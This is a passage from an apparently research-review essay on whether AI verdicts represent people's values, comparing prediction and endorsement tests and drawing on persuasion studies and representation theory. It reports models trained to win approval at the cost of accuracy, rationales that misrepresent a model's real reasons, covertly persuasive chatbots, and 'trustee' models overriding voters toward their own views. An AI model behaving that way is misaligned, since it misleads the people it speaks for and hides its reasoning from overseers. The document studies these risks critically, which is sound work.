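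If the estimate is about right, the criteria predict a person's choice roughly as well as asking another participant would. That may be accurate enough to choose one default response for everyone, but not to draw conclusions about Ilse. People who had helped create the criteria were not noticeably easier to predict than newcomers, as expected, since the scores average everyone's ratings.

The 75% figure also depends on which responses were scored. On the original four responses to each prompt, the scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs with the full list and 58% with the short one, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare. One possible reason for the better result on the new set is that it included a response rewritten to satisfy the criteria, so the test was partly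 whether people would like that rewrite. In both sets, when two responses scored almost the same, the criteria predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance, so a developer should put little weight on small differences in score.

### From an approved principle to an approved verdict

If 90% of people approve of "be honest" and 90% approve of "respect the user's choices", at least 80% must approve of both. A model could cite the first principle to call the bicycle-light message unacceptable, or the second to call it acceptable. Either verdict would rest on a principle with 90% support, so we can't tell from the approval figures which verdict people would accept.

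Different models apply the same principle differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle was relevant to a choice between two responses. When both considered it relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement is noise and part comes from different interpretations of the text. Switching to a new model may therefore change what a principle means in practice, even if the wording the public approved stays the same.

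*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from law. Developers can rewrite a rule until different models interpret it the same way, or they can tell the models which method of interpretation to use. Both should make the outcome more predictable. But models that agree on an interpretation can all differ from the people who approved the rule. For example, they might all interpret "choices" to include what a seller tells his customers, which Ilse may not have meant.

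*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can more easily understand and debate a clear set of principles than the opaque choices of paid raters. This gives a written constitution an advantage over training on people's choices alone, but people also need to see the constitution applied to cases before they can debate what effect it will have.

None of these five projects asked participants whether they accepted a verdict on a specific case that a model had derived from principles they had approved. The CoVal data come closest to connecting principles with judgments of cases, because the same people rated criteria and ranked responses for the same prompts. Researchers could use the data to check how well each person's ratings of the criteria predict that person's ranking, though participants would still not see a verdict or a rationale. A poor match would suggest that even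 very specific principles fail to capture how people judge cases.

In *Living constitutions* (November 2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose that countries developing their own models, such as Denmark, draft, test and revise a constitution in repeated cycles that involve the public. Each provision would carry the label "settled" if people agree, "contested" if informed people still disagree because their values differ, or "underdetermined" if the drafters have deliberately left the question open until someone applies the rule. For contested provisions, the constitution would record the minority's wording alongside the main one.

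These labels would at least stop a developer from presenting a disputed principle as the public's view. If people who agree with Karin think honesty toward customers is the seller's business, their version would appear next to Ilse's. Beltoft and colleagues let developers and the organizations that use the model decide how the model should act on a contested provision. It could present both views, follow the main wording by default, or pass the decision to a human. Their evidence comes from a simulation of the drafting process. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deciding body. This addresses whether hostile participants could corrupt the text, but not whether people would recognize their principles in the model's verdicts. The cycles of testing would be a natural place to check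 that.

The table lists the five projects by what participants judged, from general rules to complete responses.

| Project | Who took part | What they judged | Which test it amounts to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | One-sentence rules | Neither: a vote on principles | Rules above the cutoff of 0.723 became the constitution; other people rated the trained model |
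| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US adults | A card of their own values, stories about becoming wiser, and their value's final position | Close to an endorsement test, but for values instead of verdicts | 89.1% felt well represented; 89% thought the position fair |
| *Beyond Preferences* | 101 people in two surveys | Two whole constitutions, or single principles from them | Neither: a comparison of texts | 80% preferred the same constitution; little difference between single principles |
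| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four responses per prompt | Prediction test of the Model Spec and the model applying it | About 80% agreement; participants never saw the final rule changes |
| Hitzig and colleagues | 982 people, 685 of them from OpenAI's study | Three new responses per prompt | Prediction test of criteria that the public wrote and rated | A little over 60% for individual choices; 75 to 76% for the crowd's ordering |

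## How far can a persuasive rationale raise acceptance?

Ilse rated the bicycle-light conversation 2 out of 7, then accepted a verdict of "acceptable" after reading a two-sentence rationale for it. She might have rejected the verdict without the rationale. At least three things could explain why she accepted it.

Ilse may have learned something from the rationale. Suppose the assistant's draft also offered buyers a free return, and she had skimmed past that line. A rationale that mentions the offer gives her a good reason to reconsider, and she would probably keep her new opinion even after forgetting the rationale.

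The rationale may instead have persuaded her regardless of the merits of the case. If so, the same writer could have argued the other side and persuaded Karin, who gave the conversation a 5, that it was "unacceptable".

Or Ilse may have said yes without weighing the argument much, just because a fluent paragraph that quoted her own survey answer made it seem that the system understood her.

Persuasion and the impression of competence both cause endorsement inflation, a rise in the endorsement rate that comes from how a developer presents or argues for a verdict and not from a better match with people's independent views. Information is harder to classify, because Ilse's old rating may no longer express what she thinks. Researchers can tell the three routes apart by changing the rationale:

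| Change | If rationales inform | If they persuade whatever the merits | If they signal competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue equally well for the opposite verdict | Acceptance rises mainly for the verdict that the facts support | Acceptance rises for both verdicts | Acceptance rises for both verdicts |
| Keep the length and fluency, remove the reasons | The rise disappears | The rise disappears | Most of the rise remains |
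| State the facts with no verdict or argument | People's own ratings change anyway | Ratings barely change | Ratings barely change |

A real rationale can do all three at once, so an experiment will usually show a mixture.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Most experiments on AI explanations use tasks with a right answer. That makes it easy to check whether explanations help people accept correct advice in particular or just make them accept more advice overall.

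In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each make 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

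People followed the model's predictions more often when they came with explanations, but their answers were no more accurate. This may be because the explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, according to an exploratory analysis. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so they had some chance to notice that a prediction with a good explanation could still be wrong.

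Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. This fits the competence route better than the persuasion route, since a plain paragraph was enough to raise reliance.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, got a more favorable result. They asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. People accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice did not clearly change (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). Overall, explanations made people's decisions more accurate by about three percentage points.

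But much of that gain depends on the advice being mostly right. People's overall accuracy is

share of right advice × rate of accepting it + share of wrong advice × rate of rejecting it.

At the observed rates, with advice that is right 75% of the time, explanations raise accuracy from 62.4% (0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0) to 65.4% (0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7). If people behaved the same way when only 25% of the advice was right, accuracy would fall from 47.5% to 46.9%. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly for right and wrong advice.

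The same experiment also tested the competence route. Some participants also saw two partial assessments, one based on the car's photos and the other on its specifications. When these agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. A rationale that cites two of Ilse's principles for a verdict might raise acceptance in the same way, even if a model could have found two to support any verdict.

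### When the label is a matter of interpretation

The political slant of a news article is closer to Ilse's case, because reasonable readers disagree about it. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people each classified three short news items as left, center or right. They then saw GPT-4's label and explanation for each item and classified it again. The researchers compared the answers with a reference label for the publisher.

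Where the model matched the reference, people's agreement with the model rose from 67.9% to 76.1%. Where it departed from the reference, agreement rose from 54.8% to 67.6%. The second rise is larger partly because more people initially disagreed. The net movement toward the model was 25% of the initial disagreements in the first case and 28% in the second. People's confidence also rose by about the same amount in both cases.

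A label that differed from the reference could still be correct, because a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral paragraph. But two trained annotators matched the reference on 90% and 82% of the items, while GPT-4 matched it on only about half. GPT-4's labels were far less reliable by this standard, yet people moved toward them.

The length of the explanation seemed to matter. People changed 19.9% of their answers after a three-point explanation and 7.5% after a single sentence. The longer explanations went with more changes both toward and away from the reference label. When the model matched the reference, people changed 12 answers to the reference label after long explanations and 4 after short ones. When the model differed from the reference, they changed 13 answers away from the reference label after long explanations and 5 after short ones.

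Part of this could be due to the labels themselves. No group saw a label without an explanation, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the label alone. The model also wrote the short and long explanations in separate runs, which gave different labels for 8 of the 60 articles.

### What happens when people can check

If explanations work by informing people, they should matter less when people can easily get the information themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, along with a model's verdict and stated certainty. Two documents that the model had used were one click away. A third of the participants got an explanation of the verdict, a third got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest got neither.

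The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the model's verdict. Participants most often said they based their decisions on the documents, and all but three opened at least one. However, 83% of those without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The explanations apparently replaced some of the checking, which saves effort but is risky if they don't summarize the evidence fairly.

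The table compares agreement with the model in the three experiments that reported it separately for right and wrong advice. For Wang and colleagues, "right" means the model's label matched the reference.

| Experiment | Comparison | Agreement with right advice | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Without and with an explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
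| Wang and colleagues | Before and after seeing the label and explanation | 67.9% → 76.1% | 54.8% → 67.6% |
| Warren and colleagues | Without and with an explanation of the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |

Agreement rose in every cell, though the differences in the last row are small enough to be chance. Explanations did not clearly make people better at rejecting wrong advice in any of the three. People's baseline ability to reject it differed, and was highest where they could read the evidence.

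### Moral advice

Judging a moral dilemma is closer to judging an assistant's behavior, because nobody can look up the answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) also compared advice with and without an argument, which Wang and colleagues could not do. Its 1,269 participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing. Half of the versions included an argument, and the other half contained only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

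The table shows how many participants judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect on people's judgments, and adding an argument did not measurably increase it. When the advice came from ChatGPT, the two opposite recommendations produced judgments 54 percentage points apart without arguments and 43 points apart with them. Everyone received some advice, so the gap combines the effects of both recommendations. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice, and perhaps justify the choice to themselves afterwards.

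If this holds for verdicts about AI behavior, a bare verdict could inflate endorsement as much as an argued one, and removing the rationale from an endorsement test would not fix the problem. But it may not carry over fully. Deciding whether a sales message was acceptable is much less distressing than deciding whether to kill someone. The arguments were also a few sentences written by ChatGPT in December 2022, and current models argue far better. The eight groups averaged about 160 people each, so the experiment could also have missed a five-point effect.

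Among participants who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 when the advice included an argument and 3.49 when it did not. The argument made the advice seem more plausible but didn't lead more people to follow it. The question "Does this represent your view?" may measure something between how plausible people find the advice and whether they follow it. If Ilse takes it to mean "is this a fair account of someone like me?", a good argument could raise her acceptance even if it doesn't change her own judgment of the case.

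### Longer conversations about morality

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older participants judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a model's counterarguments. Afterward, 32.3% reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 36.9% in the other. This resembles showing Ilse a rationale for a verdict that contradicts her rating. Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that some people would have reversed even if the model had disagreed without giving arguments, but these figures don't show how many.

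Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested opposing moral arguments. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots and judged them again. One chatbot argued from rules that nobody should break, and the other argued for whatever produces the best overall consequences. Each chatbot moved people toward the principles it argued from. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to good consequences. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

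The opposite arguments were equally successful, which suggests that they persuaded people regardless of merit. But the researchers measured the two kinds of attachment separately, and each chatbot strengthened one without weakening the other, so each group may have learned to appreciate a consideration it had neglected without giving anything up. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. That makes it unlikely that people were just being polite to the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the arguments were good, since people can internalize bad ones too.

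Asking people whether the rationale influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and four others with a neutral one. The first chatbot made their judgments stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The neutral chatbot did not change their judgments. Yet participants did not notice any attempt to persuade them, and they rated the two chatbots as equally convincing.

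People may also give a model's moral reasoning more credit than it deserves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which some users rated models' moral advice as comparable to human counsel or more trustworthy. In its own tests, four models' verdicts on everyday conflicts were stable under small edits to the text but highly sensitive to the narrator's point of view. A model might reach one verdict from the seller's account of the bicycle-light story and another from a buyer's, and write an equally trustworthy-sounding rationale for each.

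### How political experiments measure the effect

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model that argued for one side, and everyone rated the statement again.

A rationale is a short text, so the most relevant groups are those that read a single 200-word message rather than having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than its message, so the message's effect was about 7 points. The figures for GPT-4.5 give almost the same result.

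Seven points out of 100 is 0.4 points on Ilse's scale from 1 to 7. An average message would not move her from a 2 to the acceptable side of the midpoint. But many people who were already close to the midpoint could cross it, and each of them would count as a full yes in an endorsement rate. Ilse can also accept a verdict without changing her rating, so acceptance could rise by more than attitudes do.

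Such changes can look large when studies count the people on each side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college tuition that state residents pay. Conversations with four chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with human persuaders, who included world champion debaters.

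### Do the arguments work because they inform?

Models were most persuasive in the 2025 UK experiments when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points in total, which is mildly reassuring about rationales that quote a person's own principles to them.

The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people may not simply be learning from the models. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether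 they were true. Participants could hardly have checked 20 or more claims in a nine-minute conversation, so a long list may persuade partly by making the model seem competent.

The effect also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive.

A more direct test of merit is to have models argue for something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to mislead raised belief in conspiracy theories, and that debunking had no inherent advantage on average. But debunking was more likely to change someone's belief very substantially, and it had roughly three times as much effect on what people were willing to post on social media. Requiring the models to be truthful did not make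 their debunking less effective, so allowing only accurate rationales may do little to reduce how well they inform people.

Keeping rationales short should help too. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and typing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it lost its lead over debaters who had practiced against it. Another option is to warn people beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who saw a general warning before a persuasive conversation with people who didn't, and one of its studies included a third group who were told about the model's specific motives. A warning doesn't change the arguments, so any protection it gives must come from how people respond to them.

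### What changes when a model is trained to win approval

A developer who collects many endorsement answers may want to train on them, rewarding the model each time someone says yes. Let *p* be the share of verdicts that match people's independent views, *a* the rate at which people accept matching verdicts, and *b* the rate at which they accept contradicting ones. Then

endorsement rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

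Suppose *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, which gives an endorsement rate of 75%. If the model gets better at predicting people and *p* rises to 0.8, the rate rises to 80%. If it instead learns to write more convincing rationales for verdicts that are wrong about people, and *b* rises to 0.7, the rate rises to 84% with no gain in accuracy. Training rewards both changes and favors whichever is easier to learn.

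The problem also reinforces itself, because training rewards accuracy less as *b* rises. Raising *p* by one percentage point raises the endorsement rate by *a* − *b* points, which is half a point at the start but only 0.2 points once *b* has reached 0.7. If people accept contradicting verdicts as readily as matching ones, training no longer rewards accuracy.

Ordinary training on human feedback can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that it raised people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. The UK political experiments of 2025 optimized for persuasion directly. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

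For open models, this selection added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for inaccurate claims. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points of persuasion to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

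Training on successful conversations did not always have this effect. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness hardly changed. The danger comes from rewarding a model for winning agreement, or from selecting responses that win it.

The Habermas Machine uses a related form of selection, picking the drafts that rank highest in its predictions. This can favor positions that suit the group better, wording that appeals to people, or both. Endorsement ratings alone can't show which raised the score.

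Approval is also weak evidence that a rationale gives the model's real reasons. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Ilse sees only the text, so she would approve a convincing invention as readily as an accurate account.

A developer could avoid the incentive by training the model's verdicts only on independent ratings and using people's acceptance only for evaluation. However, training would then not correct the model when it predicts Ilse's rating of 2 but wrongly attributes it to a distrust of salespeople. One compromise is to train on her objections to the reasons only when the verdict already matches her rating, so that training doesn't reward the model for defending verdicts that don't match.

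### "Does this represent you?" has no answer key

In the used-car experiment, three independent experts decided whether each price was reasonable, but no expert can decide whether "acceptable" is Ilse's view. The nearest equivalent of wrong advice is a verdict that contradicts her independent rating, but the rationale may change the view that the rating recorded. Ilse may sincerely hold a new opinion after accepting an argument about honesty, whereas a car's price is still too high after a buyer accepts bad advice about it.

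This could make her harder or easier to persuade than the people in these experiments. She knows her own values better than a stranger knows used cars, which should help her notice when a verdict doesn't fit. But she has less to check it against. Warren and colleagues' participants could open the documents behind a verdict, while Ilse's closest substitutes are the conversation itself, the principle she wrote and her earlier ratings. An endorsement test may show her these only through the model's summary.

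None of the experiments in this section included a question about whether a verdict represented the participants. Krügel and colleagues varied the recommendation and the argument separately, so their design comes closest to what a developer needs. A developer could adapt it by showing people verdicts that match or contradict their own ratings, with and without a rationale. The groups without a rationale are essential because some people may accept a contrary verdict with no argument at all. Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph survey used stories about wisdom but had no comparison group without them.

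The experiments with answer keys are least informative about people who have no settled view. When a delegate in Fell's energy study persuaded a participant to accept an answer quite different from their own, it may have changed an existing opinion or supplied the first one the participant had worked out on the subject.

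## When the two tests disagree, which should count?

Two of the possible results give a developer contradictory evidence about Ilse. In one, she accepts the verdict "acceptable" for the bicycle-light conversation, which she had rated 2. In the other, she rejects a correct verdict because its rationale includes the claim that she distrusts people who sell things.

Political theorists have long argued about a similar problem, because politicians also speak for people who are absent. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, distinguished four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the standard for each. Two of these standards closely match the two tests. The standard for the descriptive view is how accurately representatives resemble the people they represent. The standard for the symbolic view, in which representatives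 stand for those people, is how far the people accept them. Pitkin suggested that people could settle some of their disputes about what representatives should do by clarifying which view they have in mind.

The encyclopedia also describes Thomas Fossen's distinction between portraying people and acting for them, which partly settles which test should count. A company that estimates how many users would object to a kind of answer is portraying them, so it should go by their ratings. If the company publishes a verdict as Ilse's own view, or lets a delegate vote for her, it is acting for her and needs her acceptance too. It's harder to say whether her acceptance is enough when her rating contradicts it.

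### The case for the independent rating

The argument for letting the rating decide has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To represent Ilse is to track what she already thinks.
2. Her independent rating is the record of her thinking that the model has influenced least.
3. So when the rating and a later "yes" conflict, the rating should decide.

The best-known attack on the first premise is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), in which he told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not take binding instructions from them. He asked what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion". An independent rating is, by design, a determination made before discussion. If Ilse gave a 2 because she skimmed past an offer of free returns, a model that predicts her 2 reproduces her oversight.

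But this is a reason to collect a better rating, and it doesn't support the endorsement test. The researcher can point out the offer, let her reread the conversation, and ask for a new rating before she sees any verdict. The new rating is better informed and still independent of the model.

A more serious objection is that Ilse may have had no view to track. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes researchers who expect politicians to respond to people's preferences, then find that those preferences depend on context. Disch argues that the problem lies with the expectation rather than the voters. Ilse might rate the same message 2 after reading about a fraud and 4 after reading about a struggling shop. If neither number is her "real" view, more careful measurement would not help.

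The second premise holds up better. Question wording and case order can influence a rating, but the model's argument can't, and the argument's influence is the most important one to exclude when testing the model.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how reliable a single rating is. Someone who repeats her verdict 80% of the time gives her more usual one about 89% of the time, as calculated earlier. Suppose this is true of Ilse and that the model identifies her usual view 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the chance that her rating is the one that shows her usual view is

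(0.89 × 0.30) / (0.89 × 0.30 + 0.11 × 0.70) = 78%.

Her answer in the endorsement test is further evidence. Its weight depends on how much more often she accepts verdicts that fit her view than verdicts that contradict it. The table shows the chance that her usual view is "unacceptable", assuming she accepts 90% of the verdicts that fit it.

| | She accepts 40% of contradicting verdicts | She accepts 70% of contradicting verdicts |
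|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement test | 78% | 78% |
| After she accepts "acceptable" | 61% | 73% |
| After she rejects "acceptable" | 95% | 91% |

With these invented but plausible numbers, Ilse's "yes" weakens the case for her rating but doesn't overturn it. If the model were right 90% of the time, it would be slightly more reliable than one rating, and the researcher should ask Ilse to rate the case again on another day. If she chose "unacceptable" both times, there would be an 88% chance that this is her usual view, even though the model disagreed.

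All of this assumes that the rationale gave her no good reason to change her mind. Those who favor endorsement think it might have.

### The case for her endorsement

This argument has the same form:

1. Ilse has authority over what others say in her name.
2. A judgment she makes after hearing reasons outranks her first reaction.
3. So if she accepts a verdict after reading the reasons for it, her acceptance should replace her rating.

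Pitkin's account supports the first premise. She thought representatives should promote people's interests, but in a way that the person represented "does not object to what is done in his name", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her. Saward goes further in *The Representative Claim* (2006). He thinks that politicians and others make claims to represent people, and that representation comes about when an audience accepts such a claim. On his view, even winning an election does not by itself make someone a representative. Each claim includes a picture of the people and a reason why the claimant is fit to speak for people like that.

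A developer who shows Ilse a verdict makes this kind of claim. The rationale describes her as someone who puts the user's choices first, and the developer presents the model as suited to speak for such a person. She can always answer, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?"

Ilse's authority gives her refusal much more force than her acceptance. She keeps control of her own name when she refuses, and she doesn't owe anyone a good reason. But accepting gives the developer permission to speak for her, so it matters how the developer got that permission. Saward qualifies his own theory in a similar way in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (Saward, 2016), where he ties democratic legitimacy to acceptance by the appropriate people "under certain conditions".

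Without such conditions, a successful performance could pass for representation. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) raises this worry about Saward's approach, arguing that the emphasis on performance risks losing sight of whether representatives respond to people at all. Ilse's "yes" could come about in several ways that have little to do with her view:

- **Manipulation.** The rationale says the message contains no false statement and leaves out that the seller knew the true battery life. She accepts because of what it omits.
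- **Deference.** She assumes that a system with access to her survey answers must have worked out something she missed. Krügel and colleagues' participants followed bare recommendations about as often as argued ones.
- **Fatigue.** She has 100 verdicts to review. She would reject a third of them if she read them all, but she reads 60 carefully and clicks "yes" on the other 40. Her endorsement rate is 80% instead of 67%.

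The second premise is right that reflection can improve a judgment, but reading a rationale isn't the same as reflecting. A juror who has heard only the defense has more information than one who has heard nothing, but we wouldn't call her verdict considered. Similarly, Ilse read only one argument, written by the system whose verdict she was supposed to check.

We can also respect Ilse's authority more easily by asking her to judge the case herself. If she has time to read a verdict about a case, she has time to judge it, so her own judgment should come first. *Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's work, makes a similar argument about the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many people in Africa who had not asked him to, and that he hoped they were glad. It argues that he should first ask whether those people could speak for themselves, then consider helping them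 do so, and only if that fails try to find out whether they are happy with how he portrays them.

### When she refuses a correct verdict

An easier case is the model that predicted Ilse's rating correctly but gave the wrong reasons for it. She gave the conversation a 2, and rejecting the model's sentence about salespeople doesn't change that rating. The company can still count her among the people who would object, but it should not publish the rationale as hers. It should not publish the verdict under her name either, unless she accepts it with a better rationale.

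People can also reject an accurate verdict because it embarrasses them. Suppose Karin rated a crude joke about immigrants 6. When a model tells her that she finds such jokes acceptable, she is embarrassed and says the verdict doesn't represent her. Her rating may be the better guide to what she would tolerate in private, and a company that wants to predict complaints needs it. Her refusal may better show what she is willing to stand for in public, which makes it more informative if the company is asking which rules people would defend in front of others.

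Saward's example of a failed claim shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and many voters did not accept the claim. Nobody could tell from the result alone whether they rejected his portrayal or Howard himself. Ilse's "no" is ambiguous in the same way until someone asks her what she objects to.

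Accuracy doesn't give a model permission to speak for anyone, but people may treat it as though it did. The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies informal representatives, whom nobody elected and who may not know they have the role. They acquire it when an audience treats their statements as a group's own or relies on them to find out what the group wants. Salkin is careful to distinguish this kind of recognition from authorization. A model with a good prediction score could easily end up in the same position. If journalists and regulators start quoting its verdicts as "what users think", it will be speaking for users who never chose it.

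### Should a model know better than the person?

Burke said that a representative owes voters his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Theorists call a representative who uses his own judgment a trustee, and one who follows people's expressed preferences a delegate. (An AI delegate, in the sense used so far, could behave as either.) Pitkin points out that Burke thought of interests as objective and impersonal. On that view, a trustee can be right about people's interests even when they disagree with him.

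Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in each role. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters, and four models then voted on 15 policies on their behalf. Experts broadly agree about five of the policies, such as childhood vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, while the other ten, such as raising the minimum wage, are contested.

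As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter at different times in the future, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. In the simpler version, the total for each option was

*U* = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

Suppose a "yes" scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a "no" scores 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 40. If α is 0.2, "yes" wins by 70 to 52. The voter and the model's estimates are the same in both cases, so the vote depends on the α the developer chose.

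The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without any voter profile. On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted for that position much more often than delegates did. For GPT-4o, the share of votes that matched the model's position rose from 63% to 83%, and for Claude Sonnet from 57% to 72%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was very uneven across voters:

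| Fictional voters | Votes matching the model's own position, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

At least 43 of every 100 votes cast on behalf of Republicans on contested policies therefore changed sides. The models may have identified real long-term interests that these voters overlook, but those interests matched the models' own opinions suspiciously often.

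Trustees also moved toward the expert position on topics where experts agree. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the potential benefit of the trustee role. But every model's own position already matched the expert consensus on all five of these topics, so the votes would look much the same whether the trustees were following the evidence or just their own defaults. To tell which, researchers would need to test policies on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

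Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check the delegates' predictions against real votes or ask the voters whether they wanted a trustee. The researchers recommend that future studies ask people whether they endorse this kind of reasoning once they know about the trade-off. A trustee will fail the prediction test whenever it departs from a person's stated view, so only something like her endorsement can justify it. But the trustee will also be able to argue for that endorsement by appealing to her long-term interests.

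Burke's voters could vote him out. He was probably right on the issues where he went against their wishes, according to the editor's commentary in *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. But the voters were so unhappy that he could not have won in 1780, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron. Ilse cannot vote out a model that keeps overruling her, and she may not find out that it is doing so.

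A model can combine the roles of delegate and trustee. In the encyclopedia's summary, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separates whose good a representative aims at from whose judgment he relies on. Burke, for example, aimed at the good of the whole nation, while Fulay and colleagues' trustees aimed at each voter's own good, though both relied on their own judgment. A developer could also divide the judgment between the model and Ilse. The model would supply facts she lacks, such as what buyers usually do when a product falls short of its listing, and her ratings would show how much those facts matter.

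### Telling learning from manipulation

If representatives could only repeat what people already think, they could never help anyone think better. Disch (2012) uses the term "constituency paradox" for the difficulty that representatives help create the interests they claim only to stand for (*Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*). In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch adds that people want control over their representatives, and that this conflicts with their wish for creativity from them, including ideas they had not imagined themselves. The participant in Fell's energy study who learned from a delegate's answer that the real objection was to control by outside companies got some of that creativity.

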